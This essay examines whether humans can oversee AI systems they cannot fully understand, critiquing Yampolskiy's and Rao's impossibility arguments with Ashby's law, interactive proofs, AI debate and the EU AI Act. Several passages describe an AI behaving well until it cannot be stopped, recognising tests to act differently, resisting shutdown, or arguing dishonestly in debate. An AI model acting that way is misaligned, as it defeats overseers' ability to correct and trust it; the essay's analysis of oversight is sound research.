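Researchers might lack complete accounts of real neural networks because people cannot take in so much information, no short and exact account exists, or research methods are still immature. These reasons can overlap, since a network with no short account may have a complete account that is too long for anyone to learn.

Limited human capacity cannot explain the gaps in our understanding of the smallest networks, because anyone could read those networks in full. A complete account of a trillion-weight model would probably be too long for anyone to take in. But Lindsey and colleagues were trying to explain only single answers, and for most of the prompts they tried, they failed to get a satisfying account. They failed long before they could have reached the limit of what a person can remember in a lifetime, though working memory might be a more immediate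 limit.

The untidy errors in the networks that find the largest of four numbers are the best evidence that some networks have no short, exact description. Gao and colleagues also think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. We cannot determine from Rao's complexity gap theorem whether this is true.

Some past failures were clearly due to immature methods. The multiplication networks seemed to use almost every frequency until someone looked for the right ones, and two teams studying rearrangements overlooked structure that a third team then found. These examples are encouraging, but both tasks have a neat mathematical theory that researchers used to decide what to try next. There may be no such theory for most of what a language model does.

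Researchers could test the methods on networks whose contents they already know. They could build some networks from short programs and others from long random tables, then give both kinds to people who don't know which is which. If the methods often missed the short programs, failing to find a short account of a language model would be very weak evidence that none exists. Repeated failures would be better evidence if the methods reliably found the short programs, though because of Chaitin's theorem they could never be conclusive.

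Researchers could also look for cases where a short explanation exists but people cannot use it. An AI system could search for a short explanation of a network, and a proof like those of Gross and colleagues could check its accuracy. People would then study the explanation and try to predict what the network does with new inputs, while a comparison group spent the same time practising without it. If those with the explanation did much better, better methods would have been enough. If they did no better after years of training and many rewrites of the explanation, limited human capacity or an alien concept would become a more likely reason for the failure. If the AI system never found a short explanation that passed the check, the problem would more likely lie in the network or the search than in people's ability to understand it.

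## How much understanding human oversight requires

Companies already run AI systems that nobody fully understands, and people have to check, correct and sometimes stop these systems. Yampolskiy doubts that people can keep doing this once the systems are more intelligent than humans, and he counts the pigeonhole passage as part of his evidence.

### From understanding to control

In the journal version of his controllability paper, Yampolskiy quotes the passage under one of fifteen headings of evidence from AI safety research. He doesn't explain there why a person who cannot fully understand a system cannot control it. He comes closest to explaining this in a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, where he says "to have meaningful control, you have to understand the situation". By this he means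 knowing what is happening, why, and what is likely to happen next.

Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. There are possible AI systems that no human can fully understand.
2. A person can fully control a system only if they fully understand it.
3. Therefore no human can fully control those systems.

The second premise is missing from the paper, and the interview supports only a weaker version of it. Drivers need to understand what is happening on the road, but they can stop a car safely without knowing how petrol burns.

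Whether the premise is true depends on what control means. Yampolskiy sometimes sets a very high standard, where complete control includes being able to keep a system's IQ between 70 and 80 or remove its ability to remember faces. People would probably have to understand a system very well to do that. But he also writes that remaining in control means having the final say in what the system does, and in the interview he asks that humanity be able to undo any change and not be in danger. People might be able to meet these standards with much less understanding.

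Yampolskiy illustrates the types of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control it pulls over at the first safe place, and under aligned control it drives to a rest stop because the passenger probably wants a toilet. Under delegated control the car takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. A passenger with explicit control needs to know only that the command works, while a passenger under delegated control has given up the decision, however well they understand the car. His proof that explicit control fails uses an order to disobey and doesn't mention understanding.

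### Supervising without a complete explanation

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how these drugs cause unconsciousness, but anaesthetists control them well. They monitor the patient's breathing, blood pressure and oxygen, they know roughly what a change of dose will do, and they can keep the patient alive until the drug wears off. Understanding something is also not enough to control it, since astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead but can't change when they happen.

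In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy accepts that people may learn to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty, even though they cannot predict every step a more intelligent system will take. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would choose each turn, but they could make sure it played only legal moves, and they could switch it off.

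In the interview, the host Lucas Perry objects that parents give children simplified explanations, and the children still do well because their parents care about them. Yampolskiy replies that someone in the child's position has surrendered control. This seems right, but it also means a person can be safe without control or understanding. However, children are safe only because of their parents' motives, which they never had to check, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check the equivalent in an AI system.

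Yampolskiy's best reply to examples like anaesthesia is that a drug does not try to fool the people monitoring its effects. He refers to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people can still stop it and turns against them later. He sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. If he is right, a long record of safe use would be much weaker evidence of future safety for an AI system than for a drug.

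A system doesn't need many states to mislead people. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software was tiny compared with a language model, yet regulators had missed it for years. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on the road, without understanding the code.

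A capable AI system might recognise the road test too. Its supervisors would then need tests it can't distinguish from ordinary use, or a way to look inside it, which interpretability researchers can so far do only in part. But they would only need to find out whether the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

Yampolskiy also argues that ordinary safety standards are too low. A system that was 99.9% safe and made a billion decisions a minute would make a million bad ones in that time. Most bad decisions are not disasters, so the chance that a decision causes irreversible harm matters more. Keeping the risk of such harm below 1% a year at this speed would require a chance of less than about 2 in 10^17 per decision, which nobody could confirm by testing. But this calculation assumes that nobody can intervene between the decision and the harm. Supervisors could slow the system down,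 or make it ask permission before the few kinds of irreversible action.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a counting result about control, the law of requisite variety. He used "variety" for the number of different possibilities in a set. The law applies to a regulator that tries to keep something steady when different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if it responded to them in the same way. The number of possible outcomes is then at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

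For example, a dial might have positions 0 to 5 and start at 0. Something pushes it forward zero to five steps. An operator sees the push and wants to return the dial to 0, but can turn it back only zero, two or four steps.

| Push | Operator turns it back by | Final position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

There are six pushes and only three responses, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two pushes must get the same response. Those two pushes leave the dial in different positions. The dial must therefore have at least 6/3 = 2 possible final positions, and the operator achieves this minimum. To return the dial to 0 every time, the operator would need six responses.

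Human supervisors can pass on only a limited amount of information per second. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby's remark that intelligence, as tests measure it, is the power to select right answers, so it cannot exceed a person's capacity to pass on information. A supervisor who can make choices at only about 10 bits per second cannot personally make every choice for a system that needs thousands.

But the law applies only to differences that matter to the goal. Suppose positions 0, 1 and 2 are all safe, and 3, 4 and 5 are dangerous. An operator can then always keep the dial safe with only two responses, leaving it alone or turning it back three steps. The air in an ordinary room has about 10^27 molecules and an enormous number of possible states. A thermostat can still keep the room within a degree or so of 20 °C by turning the heating on and off, because that goal doesn't depend on where each molecule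 is.

The supervisors of an AI system therefore need as many different responses as its possible failures call for. If switching the system off would be a good response to every failure, one button might be enough. The supervisors of a system that runs a power grid would need more responses, because switching it off could cause a blackout. Ashby's law also assumes that the responses work, but Yampolskiy points out that an advanced system might resist being switched off because it could not then achieve its goal.

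He draws a stronger conclusion from a later theorem, by Roger Conant and Ashby, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. He argues that people cannot control superintelligent systems because they cannot model them. But Conant and Ashby use "model" in a very weak sense. They proved that the simplest of the best possible regulators always responds to the same state of the system in the same way, and many different states can share one response. The thermostat is a model of the room in this sense, although it distinguishes only "too cold" from "warm enough".

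Ashby also pointed out that a regulator will always allow some errors if it learns only from them. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating only after the room has cooled slightly. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would receive no information about when to act. These errors are harmless in a heating system, but supervisors of an AI who wait for visible damage will be too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

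### Checking answers that one could not find

Yampolskiy also argues that whatever controls a superintelligent system must be at least as intelligent as the system. People would then need a second controlled superintelligence to control the first, a third to control the second, and so on without end. This argument leaves out the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a couple of minutes by making sure each row, column and box contains every digit once.

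Some results seem to show that people cannot check AI systems. Yampolskiy cites Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who conclude that an observer cannot always establish, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, that the robot will always obey a set of rules. Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to prove a similar result about harm.

Like Rice's theorem, these results concern arbitrary programs. They still allow a cautious test that sometimes returns "unknown", as the deciders for Turing machines do. Supervisors could refuse to run any system that did not pass. They would reject some safe systems, but if the test passed only safe systems, they would never approve a harmful one.

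Yampolskiy replies that in practice developers will give us something close to an arbitrary program. He estimates from conference attendance that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, he says, there is only about a 9% chance that they will build the first general AI. But a system that other researchers build is not an arbitrary program, and supervisors could still refuse to run it if they had the authority to do so. Whether they have that authority does not depend on any theorem.

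A checker who can ask questions and toss coins can verify much more than sudoku solutions. Suppose someone with red-green colour blindness has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether the balls were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though they cannot see the difference.

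Computer scientists call this kind of conversation an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier. One of the main techniques lets the verifier check a sum that is too long to calculate. Suppose the prover claims that the values of g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y add up to 10 over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1, which leaves a formula in x alone, 4x + 3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. They do, since 3 + 7 = 10.
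2. The verifier chooses a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 23, so g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) should add up to 23.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(5, y), which is 13y + 5. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23 as required.
4. The verifier chooses a random number for y, say 7, and calculates g(5, 7) directly. The answer is 96, which matches 13 × 7 + 5.

A prover who claimed the sum was 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4x + 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random number from a large range. The prover would then have to defend that wrong value, and the verifier would probably discover the lie at the end. This sum has only four terms, but with 100 variables it would have about 1.3 × 10^30 terms, and the verifier would still need only 100 rounds.

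In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, used this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a fast verifier can check a prover's answers in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A verifier can therefore check claims about computations that it could not run itself, so a checker does not always have to be as powerful as what it checks.

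Interactive proofs are much harder to apply to the safety of an AI system, because they work only for precise mathematical claims. Nobody knows how to turn "This model will never harm anyone" into such a claim. People who had checked an interactive proof might also still not understand why the claim was true, as with machine-checked proofs in mathematics.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using a similar idea for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and argue about them, and a human judge decides which was more truthful. The researchers hoped it would be easier to expose a lie than to defend one.

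Hex again shows why this might work. Suppose one system says that White can win from a certain position and the other says that Black can. They could settle it by playing on from there. If both played perfectly, the judge would only have to see who won that one game, and could ignore the enormous number of other possible games. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, debate lets a fast judge settle any question in PSPACE.

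They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, received only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random, but 88.9% when two opposing systems chose which ones to reveal.

Experiments on debate between language models have given mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they had not read, while two models that had read it argued for different answers and could quote from it. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker models as judges, found that debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate did not consistently help. Supervising a more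 intelligent system is probably more like these tasks, because the judge may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

A more basic problem is that a debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people. For example, suppose someone makes a 2,000-bit number N by multiplying two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that no whole number from 2 up to the square root of N divides N. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that N is not prime, so the claim must be false.

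The dishonest debater then splits the range into two halves and claims that neither contains a divisor. To continue, the honest debater must say which half does, but no one knows a practical way to find out. Guessing works half the time, and reaching the divisor would take about a thousand correct guesses. In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but many arguments about an AI system would have no such test.

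Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025. One debater breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to pick out a false one. They proved that under certain conditions an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. One condition is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The argument about divisors fails this condition, because a single false claim among an enormous number makes the conclusion wrong. Honest debaters would therefore have to find arguments that meet the condition, and it isn't clear that one always exists.

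### When there is twice as much to review

Even if people can check one piece of an AI system's work, they may not have time to check all of it. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues examined 802 developers whose code output doubled. If nothing else changes, the developers' coworkers have twice as much code to review.

Suppose a team writes 1,500 lines of code a day and one person can review 400 lines an hour. Reviewing everything takes 3.75 hours a day. If the team doubles its output, that rises to 7.5 hours. The team then has to spend more time on review, read faster or leave some of the code unread.

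Reading faster seems to be a poor solution. In a 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, Jason Cohen found that reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Some of that code may have had fewer defects, so speed may not be the whole reason. But people probably can't read much faster and still notice as much.

The team could also have an AI system review the code. The human reviewers would then need to know how often it misses serious errors, which they could estimate by planting errors and counting how many it finds. This takes much less time than reading all the code. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, and if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss its own mistakes.

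A person can fail to supervise a system because there is too much simple work to check, long before its design becomes too large to understand. This can happen even when the code consists of short functions that any of the reviewers could understand in five minutes, and it doesn't depend on how many states a brain can have.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, watch for unexpected behaviour, and override or stop the system. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated answers. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually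 confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending.

The word "relevant" means this standard requires much less than full understanding. Someone who oversees a hiring system might need to know that it often underrates people with gaps in their careers, and how to correct a score. They don't need to distinguish the system's design from every other possible design, so the counting argument is no objection to Article 14.

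Overseers may also fall short because the developers of a large language model do not know all its capacities and limitations, and so cannot fully inform them. Even with good information, people may do the job badly. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from the available evidence that people are unable to do what such policies expect. An overseer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may meet the formal requirements and still catch very few mistakes.

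### Rao's regulatory theorem

Rao claims to prove a more general limit on regulation. According to his theorem, no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities with explanations that people can interpret and that have negligible error.

Rao argues that if capabilities are unrestricted, a model can be far too complex for people to interpret. By his complexity gap theorem, any explanation simple enough for people to understand will be wrong somewhere. He adds that if the model is complex enough, the error will be too large to ignore.

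This last step does not follow, because Rao's lower limit on the error does not grow with the model's complexity. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a score of 0.5, plus or minus a random amount of less than a millionth, which it looks up in an enormous table. The model can be arbitrarily complex, but the description "the score is 0.5" is never wrong by more than a millionth, and anyone can understand it.

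The theorem is more convincing for models that answer yes or no, where an answer can't be slightly wrong. But a single wrong answer may still be negligible, for example if it is about an applicant who will never exist.

Rao also treats capability and complexity as if they increased together. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, although it would take far too long to run. So a limit on Kolmogorov complexity would not necessarily limit what a system can do, and a very complex system might do nothing useful. Rao's proof doesn't establish a conflict between capability and interpretability, though there may well be one in practice.

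His practical suggestions are more useful than the theorem. He says regulators can limit the complexity of models, accept some error in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand and look for other standards. He also recommends different requirements for different purposes, each with its own range of inputs and acceptable error. Someone appealing a refused loan needs an explanation that is accurate for applicants like them, while an auditor may need one that covers all applicants.

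Rao suspects that Article 13 of the AI Act, on transparency, may contradict itself, because it requires users to be able to interpret the outputs of systems that must also be accurate. But the article requires enough transparency for people to use a system appropriately, which they could have without a nearly perfect explanation of the whole model. He also wants regulators to assess whether an explanation requirement is mathematically achievable before they impose it. They could show that it is by producing an explanation that meets it. Showing that it isn't would usually be much harder, because there is no general method for calculating how complex the simplest adequate explanation must be.
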